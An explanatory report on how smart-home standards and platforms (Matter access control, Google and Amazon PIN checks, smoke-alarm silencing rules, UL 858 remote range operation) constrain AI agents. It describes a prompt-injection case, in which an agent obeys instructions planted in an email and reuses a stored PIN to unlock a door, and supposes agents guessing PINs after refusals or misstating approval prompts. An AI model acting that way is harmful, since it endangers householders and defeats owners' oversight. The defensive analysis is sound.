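Google's ban on unlocking and Home Assistant's exposure list take effect on the platform, before a command reaches the device. Matter adds a check on the device itself. Each Matter lamp, lock or thermostat stores a list of the controllers that may use it and blocks all others. An owner could in principle use these lists to let an agent switch the lamps but only read the lock, but most agents send their commands through the platform's own controller, so the device can't distinguish an agent's command from the owner's.

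The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group that publishes Matter, released the current version, 1.6, in June 2026. It normally issues two versions a year.

### How a controller gains access

A controller is the phone, speaker or hub that sends Matter commands. When an owner adds a new lock, the controller that sets it up has full rights over it during setup. The controller gives the lock a certificate that makes it part of a fabric, Matter's term for a group of devices and controllers that trust the same certificate issuer. Each platform normally runs its own fabric, so a lock that works with both Google Home and Apple Home belongs to two.

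According to Pigweed's *Access Control Guide*, which documents the software kit for building Matter products, setup also creates the first entry in the lock's access control list. This entry gives lasting full rights to the controller that the setup program names, which is typically the program itself. The controller then proves its identity with a certificate containing its number on the fabric, and the lock looks for that number in its list. If no entry grants the right that a request needs, the lock returns "Access Denied".

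A device on the home Wi-Fi cannot open a Matter lock without a certificate for the lock's fabric. A compromised television on the same network has no such certificate, so the lock would reject its commands.

### What an entry contains

An access control entry has four fields: a privilege, an authentication mode, a list of subjects and a list of targets. The privilege sets how much access the entry grants. The descriptions in this table follow *Old Macdonald*, the documentation of a small indoor farming project, which explains the privilege levels more plainly than the official guide does.

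| Privilege | What it allows | Also includes |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state and events, but not its access control list | Nothing else |
| Operate | Using the device for its main function | View |
| Manage | Changing settings and configuration | Operate, View |
| Administer | Reading and changing the access control list | Manage, Operate, View |

By default, a controller needs the View privilege to read a value and Operate to send a command or change a setting. Matter groups related readings, settings and commands into clusters, much as SmartThings groups them into capabilities. A cluster can require a higher privilege for particular operations, such as Manage to change certain settings.

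The authentication mode is either an individual certificate or group membership. In group mode, the entry names the group and every member gets the same access, which suits a wall switch that controls six lamps at once. Group mode would be a poor choice for an agent, because the agent would also gain any permission the owner later gave the group.

An entry's subjects are the controllers or groups it applies to, and its targets are the parts of the device they may use. A target can be a cluster, such as On/Off, an endpoint, or a combination of the two. An endpoint is a separately controllable part of a device, such as one socket of a double outlet. If the entry lists no targets, it covers the whole device. If it lists no subjects, it applies to any controller or group using that authentication mode.

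An entry can only grant access. The specification text reproduced in Matter.js, an open-source implementation of the standard, describes each entry as "a single grant of privilege". To restrict a controller, an administrator therefore has to remove or narrow the entry that gave it too much access. Adding an entry that grants View to a controller that already has Administer does not change that controller's access.

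### An agent that may use the lamp but not the lock

Suppose an agent has a controller of its own, number 4444 on the fabric, and the platform's controller is number 112233. The lamp and the lock are separate devices, so each needs its own entries:

| Stored on | Privilege | Authentication | Subject | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Administer | Certificate | 112233 | Whole device |
| Lamp | Operate | Certificate | 4444 | On/Off and Level Control clusters |
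| Lock | Administer | Certificate | 112233 | Whole device |
| Lock | View | Certificate | 4444 | Door Lock cluster |

When a request arrives, the device finds the entries that match the sender's authentication mode, its number and the part of the device it wants to use. It then compares the privileges they grant with the one the request needs. The agent's controller gets these results under the default privileges:

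| Request from 4444 | Privilege needed | Privilege granted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the lamp on | Operate | Operate | The lamp comes on |
| Read whether the door is locked | View | View | The lock reports its state |
| Lock the door | Operate | View | Access Denied |
| Unlock the door | Operate | View | Access Denied |

The agent can't change this by editing the lock's access control list, because that requires the Administer privilege. As with Google's ban, the agent's reason for sending the command makes no difference.

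View can still reveal how often a door has opened and how many minutes it has stood open, because a lock with a door sensor may keep those counts, according to the specification text in Matter.js. Matter's default privileges treat reading a lock's status as less sensitive than locking the door, whereas Tyche's raters ranked them the other way around. An owner who agrees with the raters can give the agent no access entry on the lock.

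Detailed rules can also exceed the space a device has for them. Matter guarantees only three entries per fabric on each device, with four subjects and three targets in each entry, although a manufacturer may allow more. The example fits within these limits, but the rules for a bridge, a single Matter device that connects many older ones, might not. Suppose a bridge connects twenty lamps, each on its own endpoint. The platform's entry uses one of the three guaranteed entries, and the other two have room to list only six of the lamps for the agent.

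The administrator could instead let the agent use the On/Off cluster anywhere on the bridge. That covers all twenty lamps with one target, but also any plug on the same bridge, including one that powers a space heater. The standard lets a target specify a device type, which could restrict the entry to lights, but according to Pigweed the software kit does not support this yet. Device types also would not distinguish one plug from another, because the "On/Off Plug-in Unit" type in the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) describes how a plug switches, not what it powers.

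With the current software kit, an administrator has to resend a device's whole access control list to change one entry, and the device applies each entry as it processes it. The administrator may lose access partway through if its own entry does not come first. This creates a small risk that an agent with the Administer privilege could accidentally cut the platform off from a lock, which is a good reason not to let agents edit these lists.

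### Why Operate covers both locking and unlocking

An owner may want an agent to lock the door at night without being able to unlock it. Matter's access control list doesn't support this. In Matter.js, the *AccessControlManager* determines a controller's privileges from its session, the endpoint and the cluster. The Door Lock cluster contains both the lock and unlock commands, and each requires the Operate privilege by default. An entry that allows locking therefore also allows unlocking, as the SmartThings lock capability did in 2015.

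The standard could require a higher privilege for unlocking, as it already does for some other lock commands. In the code that accompanies Pigweed's *Add unbolt support to door lock cluster*, deleting a stored entry code or other credential requires the Administer privilege. The unbolt command added by that change has no such requirement, so an agent with only the Operate privilege could unbolt the door but could not delete the family's entry codes.

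Water valves have the same problem. Embedded Computing Design's *Matter Working Group of CSA Publishes New Specification* reports that Matter has covered them since version 1.3. An owner might sensibly let an agent close the main valve when a sensor detects a leak, but never let the agent open it. If the standard requires the same privilege for opening and closing, the owner has to allow both or neither.

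Administrators cannot avoid this within the access control list. They could give the agent the View privilege and have a fixed rule on the platform send "lock" at eleven every night, regardless of what the agent does. That works for a routine but not for an unusual request, such as locking up early because everyone has gone to bed.

### Which controller the device sees

In the example, the agent had its own controller. An agent that connects through Home MCP or Home Assistant instead sends its request to the platform, and the platform's controller sends the command. The lock receives the command from number 112233, which has the Administer privilege, so it unlocks the door without checking the entry for 4444.

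Entries in Matter's access control list have no field for who asked the controller to send a command. The list can therefore block an unknown controller, but it can't apply a stricter rule to an agent than to the owner when both use the same controller.

Version 1.4.2 added a way for controllers to confirm cryptographically which vendors a device's administrators come from, according to Help Net Security's *What the Matter 1.4.2 update means for smart home security*. This should expose a controller that falsely claims to be Google's. But the check identifies only the company, so it does not show whether a genuine Google controller is acting for the owner or for an agent.

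A platform could use Matter's existing certificate tags to set permissions for AI agents. Several controllers can carry the same tag in their certificates, and an entry in a device's access control list can name that tag as its subject. Pigweed's guide uses a tag to make a set of controllers administrators. A platform could run a separate controller for agents' commands and put an agent tag in its certificate. Devices could then grant that tag the Operate privilege on lamps and the View privilege on locks.

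This would take the platform some work, and the limits on entries would still apply. It would do little to stop an agent that could get the platform's main controller to send its commands. But it would give the owner a second barrier, because a bug in the MCP server that let an unlock command through would not by itself open the door. A household with a programmer could presumably build something similar today by writing a separate controller with Matter.js, though few will.

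A restriction on an agent would apply only on the fabric where it was set. Administrators manage the access control entries for their own fabric, so the owner of a lock on both Google Home and Home Assistant would have to restrict the agent on each platform. If the owner forgets one, an agent connected there can still unlock the door.

### Safety features in a Matter lock

The access control list determines who may send a command. Some device types have further features that can refuse a command from an authorised controller or limit its effects. For locks, the specification text in Matter.js, from version 1.5.1, makes some of these mandatory and leaves others to the manufacturer:

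| Feature | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lock state | Reports locked, unlocked or only partly locked; may be unknown after a power cut | Mandatory |
| Remote operation status | Reports whether the lock can currently carry out remote commands | Mandatory |
| PIN for remote operation | Refuses a remote command that arrives without a PIN | The setting is mandatory on locks that support PINs and the use of credentials over the network, but can be off |
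| Lockout after wrong codes | Shuts the lock down for up to 255 seconds | Mandatory on locks that support PINs or RFID tags |
| Automatic relocking | Locks the door again a set time after any unlocking | Optional |
| Unlock with timeout | Unlocks once, then relocks after the time given in the command | Optional |
| Door position sensor | Reports whether the door itself is open or closed | Optional |

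The PIN requirement for remote operation is the strongest of these against an unwanted unlock command, because the lock enforces it whichever platform the command comes through. According to Matter.js' *DoorLockInterface.Base*, the unlock command carries an optional code, and this setting determines whether the lock requires it. A manufacturer can leave the setting off and still meet the standard. The example lock in Pigweed's code leaves it off.

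When the setting is on, both locking and unlocking require a PIN. An agent that locks the door at night therefore needs a PIN, which would presumably also let it unlock the door. If the owner gives the agent that PIN, most of the protection is lost. The same happens if a platform stores the PIN and adds it to every command automatically.

The lockout limits PIN guessing, including guesses sent in remote unlock commands when the lock requires a PIN for them. The example lock shuts down for 10 seconds after three wrong codes. At that rate, ignoring the time each attempt takes, a program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in a little over nine hours. With the strictest settings the standard allows, a 255-second shutdown after every wrong code, it would need almost 30 days. An agent that treats a refusal as an error to correct might well try a few codes, so the owner would want the platform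 to report repeated failures long before then.

Automatic relocking can shorten a mistaken unlock but not prevent it. If an agent unlocks the door at the wrong hour, the lock can relock itself after, say, 30 seconds, even if neither the agent nor the owner notices the mistake. Relocking has no effect on anyone who has already come in. A lock without a door position sensor may also extend its bolt while the door is open and report that it is locked. If an agent then told the owner that the house was secure, the error would come from the lock's report rather than the model.

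Matter also marks the unbolt command as "timed", which presumably means that the lock rejects the command if it arrives too late. This would protect against someone on the network holding back the command and delivering it later. It wouldn't protect against an agent sending the command at the wrong time, because that command would still arrive promptly.

For the plumber, the standard offers a better option than remote unlocking. A lock that supports user accounts can give a visitor a credential, such as a PIN or fingerprint, that expires a set number of minutes after its first use. The owner could send the plumber a code in advance, and no agent would have to judge who was at the door or when to open it. The plumber could still pass the code on to someone else before using it, so it is worth also limiting the plumber's access to certain days, which some locks support.

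### Thermostats that can decline a suggestion

Matter 1.6 introduced Thermostat Suggestions, a feature that suits AI agents quite well, although the Connectivity Standards Alliance doesn't present it that way. According to the Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, thermostats have generally carried out whatever command arrived, regardless of what the user recently did or prefers. A controller can now instead propose one of the thermostat's presets for a limited time. The thermostat checks the proposal against the user's preferences and current conditions, and gives a standard explanation if it declines.

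An owner who will be away for a week in January might ask an agent to turn the heating off. If the agent sends a direct command, it might switch the heating off completely. To make a suggestion instead, it has to choose a preset, perhaps an "away" setting that the owner fixed at 12 °C to protect the pipes. The suggestion also expires, so the heating doesn't stay low if the agent fails to turn it back up.

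The Alliance gives another example in which somebody adjusts the thermostat and a suggestion from a different source arrives moments later. The thermostat can leave the temperature alone because the suggestion probably isn't what the user wanted. It can do this without identifying whether the suggestion came from an agent. This would help a grandmother who has stayed behind and just turned the heating up, at least for a while.

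An agent whose suggestion the thermostat has declined could presumably still send the temperature as a direct command. MacRumors' *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026) describes controllers as sending suggestions instead of direct commands, but the Alliance's announcement does not withdraw direct commands. To close this gap, the platform would have to offer agents only suggestions.

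Version 1.6 also lets devices report their operating limits in a standard form, so a platform could check an agent's value against those limits before sending it. Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms can now report that someone has taken them off the wall or ceiling. An agent could then warn the owner about a removed alarm that might otherwise appear to be working normally.

### Shared control and slow adoption

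Another addition in 1.6, Joint Fabric, could make it harder to keep an agent away from particular devices. Until now, an owner could add the front door lock to one platform and connect an agent only to another. Joint Fabric lets controllers from several platforms run one shared fabric, and each of them can reach any device on it. An owner who joins the two platforms for convenience may let the agent reach the lock.

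The Alliance suggests Joint Fabric for households that use several platforms, newly built homes and professionally managed properties. In a managed property, the residents may not know which agents the management company has connected. The owner can keep a lock out of the shared fabric, or remove one platform's controller without setting up every device again. Separate fabrics remain available, and a device can belong to both a Joint Fabric and ordinary ones.

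These features protect a home only when both the device and the platform support them, and the Alliance lets each company decide when to add them. MacRumors notes that Apple Home does not yet support everything in Matter 1.4, which came out in November 2024, and an installed lock may predate that release. The version number of the standard is therefore a poor guide to which commands a particular device will reject, and owners need to check the settings of their own lock.

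The Connectivity Standards Alliance does not appear to have published any rules or guidance on agents' permissions. Its announcement of Matter 1.6 does not mention AI, and none of the latest headlines in its newsroom in November 2026 referred to agents, though one press article was about local AI in the home. At the CES trade show in January, the Alliance's chief executive, Tobin Richardson, gave the opening remarks at *Smarter Together*, a session on how Matter can give AI richer data about the home. For now, owners who want a stricter rule for agents than for themselves have to look for it in their smart-home platform.

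## Identity and presence checks for unlocking doors and silencing alarms

Google and Amazon both let people unlock a door by voice, but both normally require more than the spoken request. A smart speaker picks up visitors' voices as well as the owner's. According to Abode's *Amazon Alexa guide* for its alarm systems, anyone within range of the speaker could disarm a system that had no PIN. Companies designed these checks for people, and an agent relaying a request can pass some of them on its own.

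| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | Somebody knows the digits | Who that is |
| Approval on an unlocked phone | Somebody has the owner's phone and can unlock it | Whether they read what they approved |
| Recognised voice | The voice resembles one the owner registered | Whether the speaker wants this particular action |
| Key fob or phone nearby | An object is close to the device | Who is carrying it |

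### How Google asks for a PIN

When someone asks Google Assistant to unlock a door, Google collects the PIN and the lock's manufacturer checks it. Google first sends the command to the manufacturer's servers, which reply that they need a PIN. Assistant asks the person for it and resends the command with the PIN included. The manufacturer then unlocks the door or reports that the PIN is wrong. After too many failed attempts, the manufacturer can stop accepting PINs, and Assistant tells the person to use the manufacturer's app.

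Google requires a PIN for unlocking, disarming an alarm, opening a door, garage door, gate or window, switching a camera on or off, and restarting a router. Locking a door or arming an alarm needs at most a yes-or-no confirmation, so the rule treats locking and unlocking differently, which Matter's access control list cannot do. Ovens and water valves are not on the PIN list. Google's developer policies are broader and require an extra check before a command opens any device that "may have a safety concern", which could include a water valve.

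The requirement also depends on the manufacturer declaring the correct device type. Google says it may remove integrations that declare the wrong type, such as a space heater presented as a dimmable light.

A PIN is better than a yes-or-no confirmation at keeping strangers out, but it can be worse at catching mistakes. In one of Google's examples, the user asks to switch the air conditioner to heating, and Assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees. The user never mentioned 28 degrees, so the question gives them a chance to object. In the PIN example, Assistant only asks for the security code. If Assistant had picked the back door instead of the front, the owner would hear the same request and still give the code.

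Manufacturers can also make the check depend on presence. Google suggests asking for a PIN only when a key fob is not near the door. An owner carrying the fob could then unlock the door without a PIN, but leaving the fob on a hook beside the door would disable the PIN check all day.

### Turning the check off

A manufacturer whose devices connect through its cloud servers may let users turn off the extra check after they have set it up. Perrigo (2021) reported in *Google sets some guidelines for Assistant-enabled smart devices* that developers who offer this option must warn users about the security implications, and that Google supplies a template for the warning. In his view, a user who accepts the warning relieves the developer and Google of responsibility.

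One warning is a weak basis for turning off the PIN. The person who accepts it may live with others, and may have accepted it years ago, when the risk they considered was a visitor talking to the speaker. Finding the PIN a nuisance then doesn't amount to agreeing that an agent may unlock the door without one. Google avoids this problem for outside agents by barring them from unlocking doors, but a platform without such a ban could turn the PIN check back on whenever an owner connects an agent.

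Google's policies also prohibit apps that use its home-control interfaces from bypassing safety protections, even by accident. An agent's app that saved the owner's PIN and filled it in automatically would probably break this rule. But Google enforces its policies against developers, not against owners who type a PIN into a chat.

### How Amazon checks PINs and voices

Amazon keeps voice unlocking off by default. To turn it on, the owner enters their account password in the Alexa app and sets a four-digit PIN, which they must speak each time they unlock the door, according to the lock maker Schlage (2023). When the feature came out, three wrong codes disabled it, according to iClarified's *Schlage Smart Locks Gain Amazon Alexa Unlocking* (2018). Someone guessing at random therefore had a 0.03 percent chance of getting in.

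When Alexa checks the PIN, the lock's manufacturer has to trust the result. Amazon's unlock command has no parameters, so it can't carry a PIN or a record of who approved the action.

Amazon lets users who opt in to disarming their alarm by voice create a new code, which Alexa stores and checks. If the alarm company supports it, they can instead use their existing keypad PIN, which Alexa passes to the company. The company must check the PIN before disarming the system.

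The second option gives the alarm company a check of its own, which would still work if Alexa made a mistake. But the owner has to speak the keypad code aloud, perhaps in front of guests. *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, a discussion on Home Assistant's forum, describes a similar setup in which an alarm panel's code has to match the spoken PIN. A separate voice code is probably better for most homes, because a guest who overhears it can't use it at the keypad.

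Arming an alarm can leave gaps too. If a window is open, the alarm company can refuse to arm the system, and Alexa can ask whether to bypass the problem. The only bypass Amazon offers covers all the affected sensors at once, so one "yes" could leave both a window and the back door unmonitored. An agent might well say yes to get the alarm armed. Amazon is stricter about changes between modes. If the owner has armed the system for an empty house, nobody can switch it straight to night mode, which assumes people are moving about inside. They must first disarm it with the code.

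Grouping commands under a harmless name doesn't bypass the PIN check either. Alarm.com users can run several commands together as a scene, such as "Movie Night". Alexa asks for the PIN if any command in the scene unlocks a door or disarms the alarm, according to the company's guide, *Alexa echo Scenes*. The same rule suits agents, which often turn one vague request into several commands.

Amazon has stronger options for cars. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires apps that unlock a car to use either a PIN managed by the car's manufacturer or Amazon's own check, which combines voice recognition with a personal PIN or a one-time password. For remote unlocking, Amazon's check must reach at least level 400 on the company's scale of confidence in the user's identity. The manufacturer's PIN has at least four digits, and the app should remind the owner to change it every 60 days.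 After three wrong attempts in a row, the PIN stops working until the owner resets it.

Voice recognition helps against a guest who has overheard the PIN. It would help less against a good synthetic copy of the owner's voice, so it makes sense that Amazon's check also requires a PIN or password. The reason for protecting a car more than a house is less clear, since a burglar who gets into the house can often find the car keys.

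A recognised voice and a correct PIN don't show what the person meant to approve. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* addresses this with an example about ordering a taxi. Alexa recognises the speaker, reads out the destination, price and estimated ride time, and asks whether to book. It asks for the PIN only after the user says yes. A lock could use the same sequence and name the door before asking for the code.

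### When an agent relays the request

Suppose the owner gives an agent the door PIN on Monday to let the plumber in. The PIN may stay in the agent's conversation history or stored notes. On Tuesday, the agent follows instructions planted in an email and sends another unlock command with the same PIN. The manufacturer's servers accept the PIN and unlock the door. The PIN still keeps out anyone who doesn't know it, but it no longer shows that a person approved the command.

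Changing the PIN would shut the agent out until the owner told it the new one. According to Abode, Amazon recommends changing the PIN every 90 days, which is long enough for the agent to use it by mistake between changes.

A one-time password is better than a reusable one because the agent can't use it twice. But if the owner reads it out to the agent, the agent could use it for a different command from the one the owner intended. Voice recognition doesn't apply to typed requests. If the owner speaks to the agent and the agent sends its own command to the platform, the platform receives only the command, so it has no voice to check.

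How much protection a phone-based check gives depends on where the agent runs. An agent on a remote server can't provide the owner's fingerprint. An agent that operates apps on the phone may not need it, because the owner has already unlocked the phone for another purpose. The phone's location is even weaker evidence of approval. It may correctly show that the owner is home from six in the evening until eight the next morning, but an agent could send dozens of commands in that time without the owner agreeing to any of them.

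### Approval on a separate device

The remedy is to take the approval out of the agent's hands. For the plumber, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks the platform to unlock the front door, and the platform holds the command.
2. The platform sends a prompt to the owner's phone, such as "Unlock the front door once, now? Requested by your agent."
3. The owner approves with a fingerprint or the phone's passcode. The answer goes straight to the platform, so the agent never receives a code it could use again.
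4. The platform runs that one command. If the owner doesn't answer within a minute or two, the request expires.

The platform has to write the approval prompt from the pending command. If the agent wrote it, a confused agent could ask for approval to "let the plumber in" while its command disarmed the alarm. The device that shows the prompt also has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent can tap buttons on the owner's phone, approval requests have to go to a watch or another phone.

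Google's policies already accept confirmation on a secured phone as an alternative to a PIN. ServiceNow's *Configure authentication factors for AI voice agents*, a guide for its customers, rates approval through a phone notification as "High" security and a PIN as "Medium". These are a vendor's ratings for business systems rather than measurements, but ranking phone approval above a PIN seems right for a front door too.

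Approval by phone works only if somebody answers. If the owner is in a meeting with their phone on silent, the plumber waits on the doorstep. A relative with limited mobility who wants the agent to let a carer in would need their own approved phone or have to wait for someone else to respond. People also stop reading prompts they see too often, so a platform should require this approval only for a few commands, such as unlocking and disarming.

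An owner expecting a plumber could avoid the wait by approving in advance a single unlocking of the front door, for example between two and three o'clock. The agent would then have to decide when to use the approval and whether the person outside is the plumber. Even an approval given at the time doesn't confirm who is at the door, although the platform could help by including a picture from the doorbell camera in the request.

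### The Nest Protect recall

For smoke alarms, a person's location matters more than their identity. Anyone in the house may have a good reason to silence an alarm after burning toast, but they need to be close enough to see that nothing else is burning.

Nest Labs tried to make silencing an alarm easy with the Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. Owners could temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm near it, a feature called Nest Wave that was on by default. In April 2014 the company stopped selling the alarm because it found people could turn it off unintentionally, according to Carrier Management (2014). The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 440,000 units on 21 May. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) states that activity near the alarm during a fire could stop it from sounding immediately.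 Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage.

Nest Wave required someone to be present, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a deliberate wave from other movement. People move around a lot during a fire, so it was most likely to mistake other movement for a wave when the alarm was most needed.

The repair was an automatic software update that switched Nest Wave off, so nobody had to take down any of the 440,000 alarms and post them back. But the update only reached alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account. Owners of those alarms still had to check in the app that the feature was off and greyed out. Other owners had to connect their alarms to get the repair, even if they had never wanted to, but the recall also offered a refund.

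A software update can introduce a dangerous feature to an alarm as well as remove one. The 2015 edition of UL 217, the US safety standard for smoke alarms, added requirements for software updates.

### Silencing an alarm from a phone

UL 217 also limits silencing from a phone. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022), a testing company's summary of changes to the standard, describes the rules for alarms linked so that they all sound at once. The alarm that detected the smoke must have a button that silences it. Manufacturers may also allow silencing from a phone or another remote device, but that device must ask the user to confirm that they are near that alarm and have checked for smoke or fire. Canada's standard has the same wording, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) on that standard.

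This confirmation relies only on the user's word, so someone at the office could give it, and so could an agent operating the app. The standard also has rules for the alarm's radio, but one way to meet them is to show that the radio's range in the open is no more than 300 metres, which could cover a whole street.

Some manufacturers also check that the user's phone is near the device. To silence a Nest Protect from the app, the owner has to bring their phone within a few feet of the alarm that first sounded, according to Google's *Silence Nest Protect*. The app shows which alarm that is, checks the phone's proximity over Bluetooth, and has the owner hold a button for about two seconds. An agent on a server can't pass this check by sending a command. Google no longer sells the Nest Protect but still supports it.

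Cavius's separate remote control for its alarms sends the silencing signal at reduced power so that it should work only in the same room as the alarm. Kidde's *Precise location based hush test* describes a looser check. The Kidde app used to require a connection to the same Wi-Fi network as the alarm, but for alarms set up since October 2024 it can use the phone's precise location instead. Either method can show that the phone is at the house, but not that its owner has checked for a fire.

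A distance check can also fail when another device passes the command on. According to Netatmo's *What can I do when I'm in Bluetooth range*, the European standard EN 14604 allows people to silence a smoke alarm temporarily only when they have a line of sight to it. Netatmo's app normally has to be within Bluetooth range, a rough substitute for line of sight. But if the home has an Apple TV, a HomePod speaker or an iPad acting as a hub for Apple's home platform, the owner can silence the alarm for 15 minutes from anywhere. Netatmo tells these owners to make sure there is no fire first, and says it is not responsible if they use the feature out of sight of the alarm.

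In a home where a hub relays commands to the alarm, a Bluetooth presence check still works, but it detects the hub, which never leaves the house. An agent that reached the alarm through the hub would pass as easily as the owner. To prove that a person is present, the check must measure the distance to something the person carries, and the hub must not be able to respond in that item's place.

The simplest protection is to give agents no command for silencing alarms. Google's list of device types for manufacturers describes smoke detectors only as reporting whether there is smoke and how much. An agent with that access could tell an owner at work that the kitchen alarm has gone off, but the decision to silence it would stay with someone at home.

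UL 217 limits the damage if someone wrongly silences an alarm. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023), which covers a later revision of the standard, says the alarm must return to normal by itself within 10 minutes. Until then it must keep detecting smoke at slightly reduced sensitivity, so it sounds again if the fire grows, no matter who silenced it. In the standard's example, an alarm that normally sounds when smoke blocks 4 percent of light per foot may wait until smoke blocks 5 percent.

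A time limit on silencing is less effective against software than against a person, because software can resend the command every 10 minutes indefinitely and can't smell smoke. The Nest Protect has a further limit for carbon monoxide, which is odorless. After the owner has silenced a carbon monoxide alarm three times from the app, someone has to press the button on the alarm itself to silence it again.

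## Product standards for remote operation of ovens, garage doors and heaters

Safety standards restricted remote control of household appliances years before owners connected agents to them. Many of these limits depend on someone having been at the appliance, like the rule that a person must stand near a smoke alarm to silence it. Cooking on a hob is an attended operation, because the maker assumes someone is there to turn down the heat when the oil starts to smoke. Baking is usually unattended, since most people leave the kitchen while a cake is in the oven. Under the standards, this distinction determines which functions a manufacturer may open to remote control, and so which ones an agent can reach.

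### Remote control of electric ranges

UL 858 is the US safety standard for household electric ranges, which usually combine an oven and a hob. Testing companies such as Intertek certify ranges against it and withdraw certification from models that don't meet a revision by its effective date. Its Supplement SA covers ranges that accept remote commands. The supplement first took effect in July 2016, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (SUN).

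Supplement SA classes a control that responds to outside signals as an operating control, like the oven's thermostat. Intertek's notice on the 2017 revisions lists what such a control must not do:

- disable a protective control or change how it responds
- interfere with the doors, locks and interlocks that keep people away from hot, moving or live parts
- make a protective control act where an operating control would normally have acted
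- allow remote operation of functions that normally need someone present, such as cooking on the hob

The third rule is the least obvious. An oven's thermostat might hold it at 200 °C, with a cut-off that trips at a much higher temperature. If a remote control bypassed the thermostat and left the cut-off to switch the heat on and off, the oven might work for a while. But the cut-off wasn't designed for that, and there would be no backup if it failed.

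An agent can follow all of these rules and still carry out a request that isn't sensible, such as baking a lasagne for nine hours at an ordinary temperature.

A maker can avoid some testing by keeping the remote control separate from the protective controls. If the circuit diagram clearly shows that the remote control can't affect the protective ones, the testing company doesn't have to evaluate the remote control's performance and reliability. Equipment that has no direct control over the range, such as a router or a display, is exempt from the functional safety rules. An agent on a distant server is presumably exempt too, because its commands have to pass through the range's own control, so a range could be certified without anyone examining the agent that will operate it.

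The supplement also sorts cooking functions by what somebody must first do at the range. The table includes a later exception for induction hobs.

| Function | Act needed at the range | What an agent could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Baking, steaming, grilling with the door closed | Enable remote operation | Start, change and cancel cooking |
| Self-cleaning | Select self-cleaning and enable remote operation | Start the cycle |
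| Grilling with the door open | No act is enough | Not start it |
| Ordinary hob cooking | No act is enough | Only switch the hob off |
| Sensor-controlled induction cooking | Enable remote operation and switch on the cooking zone | Change the temperature, or switch the hob off |

The rule for self-cleaning is the best of the five. Ovens that clean themselves by burning off deposits heat to more than 350 °C, so anything left inside is likely to catch fire. The door must lock as soon as somebody selects self-cleaning, before any remote command can start the cycle. That person can look inside before selecting it, and nobody can add anything afterwards. An agent could then delay the cycle until electricity is cheap, such as at two in the morning, without having to check what is in the oven.

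### The 2017 change to local enabling

Local enabling is an act at the appliance, such as pressing a button, that permits remote operation. Before November 2017, Supplement SA offered two ways to do it for ordinary baking:

1. The user could program the oven remotely, but somebody then had to press a start button on the range within 10 minutes, or the range cancelled the program.
2. Somebody could set the range to remote mode with the door closed, and the user could start it remotely later. If anyone opened the door before the heating began, the range cancelled the operation. Closing the door again wasn't enough to restore it, because somebody also had to operate a control at the range.

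One looser rule replaced both the 10-minute limit and the cancellation on opening the door. Under the new rule, a person enables remote operation at the range, and the user can then use it repeatedly "regardless of door openings or local use of the appliance". Intertek's notice prints the old and new wording together, but the lettering shows what survived. The old items d, e and f became b, c and d, so a single item replaced the first three. Intertek's notice on a 2022 revision for induction hobs supports this reading, because it shows most of the surviving sentence repeated as entirely new text.

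Suppose somebody enables remote operation of an oven in March. In September a teenager leaves a pizza box inside, and the next evening an agent preheats the oven for dinner. The current rule allows this, and the box heats up with the oven. Under the old rule, opening the door would have blocked the agent until somebody operated a control at the range, and that person might well have looked inside.

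The standard now relies on a warning instead. If opening the door does not disable remote operation, the maker's instructions must tell owners not to store flammable or heat-sensitive things in the oven or near the hob. Whirlpool prints this warning in a range manual. The warning is less safe than the door condition, which protected everyone in the house, because it protects only people who have read the manual and remember it.

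The old rule was inconvenient. An owner who wanted a hot oven on getting home from work had to press the button that morning, and anyone else who opened the door during the day cancelled the setting. The current rule requires the warning only on ranges without the door condition, so manufacturers can keep the stricter design, and should if they expect agents to send commands.

A further revision came out in July 2026. ANSI's *Standard for Household Electric Ranges* (2026) lists changes to steam cooking and to a fire test, but none to Supplement SA.

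### Sensor-controlled cooking on induction hobs

The 2022 revision, which Intertek has applied to certified ranges since April 2025, added an exception to the ban on remote hob cooking. The exception covers closed-loop cooking on an induction hob, in which a sensor measures the temperature and the hob adjusts its power to hold the chosen value.

Induction hobs were the natural first choice for remote operation because they heat metal pans rather than the surface itself, and UL 858 already required them to work only with a pan in place. If someone removes the pan for more than 30 seconds, the zone must switch off and stay off until someone resets it by hand. To check that a stray piece of cutlery won't get dangerously hot, testers lay a thin iron bar on each zone at the highest setting. The bar's temperature must not rise by more than 35 °C.

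Under the exception, someone at the hob must still first enable remote operation and then switch on the zone. Remote operation isn't allowed while the zone's own control is off, and the hob must show either the current target setting or that someone is operating it remotely. The temperature setting can't exceed 316 °C.

After someone starts a cooking session in person, they can leave and the remote user can change the temperature. The rule fits an agent least well here, because starting the session doesn't limit the temperature. A cook who switches on a zone may have approved only keeping soup warm at 70 °C, but the standard would let an agent raise the setting to 316 °C. A platform could add a limit by requiring confirmation for any large increase.

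The hob relies on a temperature sensor, which may be a separate probe or camera. If the cook leaves the probe in the wrong pan, the hob could keep heating the right pan because the reading never rises. In the UL 858 test for this fault, the tester puts the sensor somewhere other than the zone it controls and sets the temperature to maximum. The system must detect the missing feedback and switch off within two minutes.

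The standard also treats holding the chosen temperature as an operating function of the sensor system. On zones rated at 350 watts or more, the system's temperature-limiting function must meet the stricter requirements for a protective control.

A later revision, which Intertek has applied since August 2026, specifies the pans for the test that checks whether cooking oil ignites. Testers use the product's own pan if the sensor is built into it, and a standard cast-iron pan if the sensor is a thermal camera. Probes for heating liquids other than oil are exempt from this test if their instructions tell the cook never to run them without liquid and to check the level periodically. So the exemption again relies on a person to check the pot. An agent can't check the level without a camera or another sensor, and it can't add liquid.

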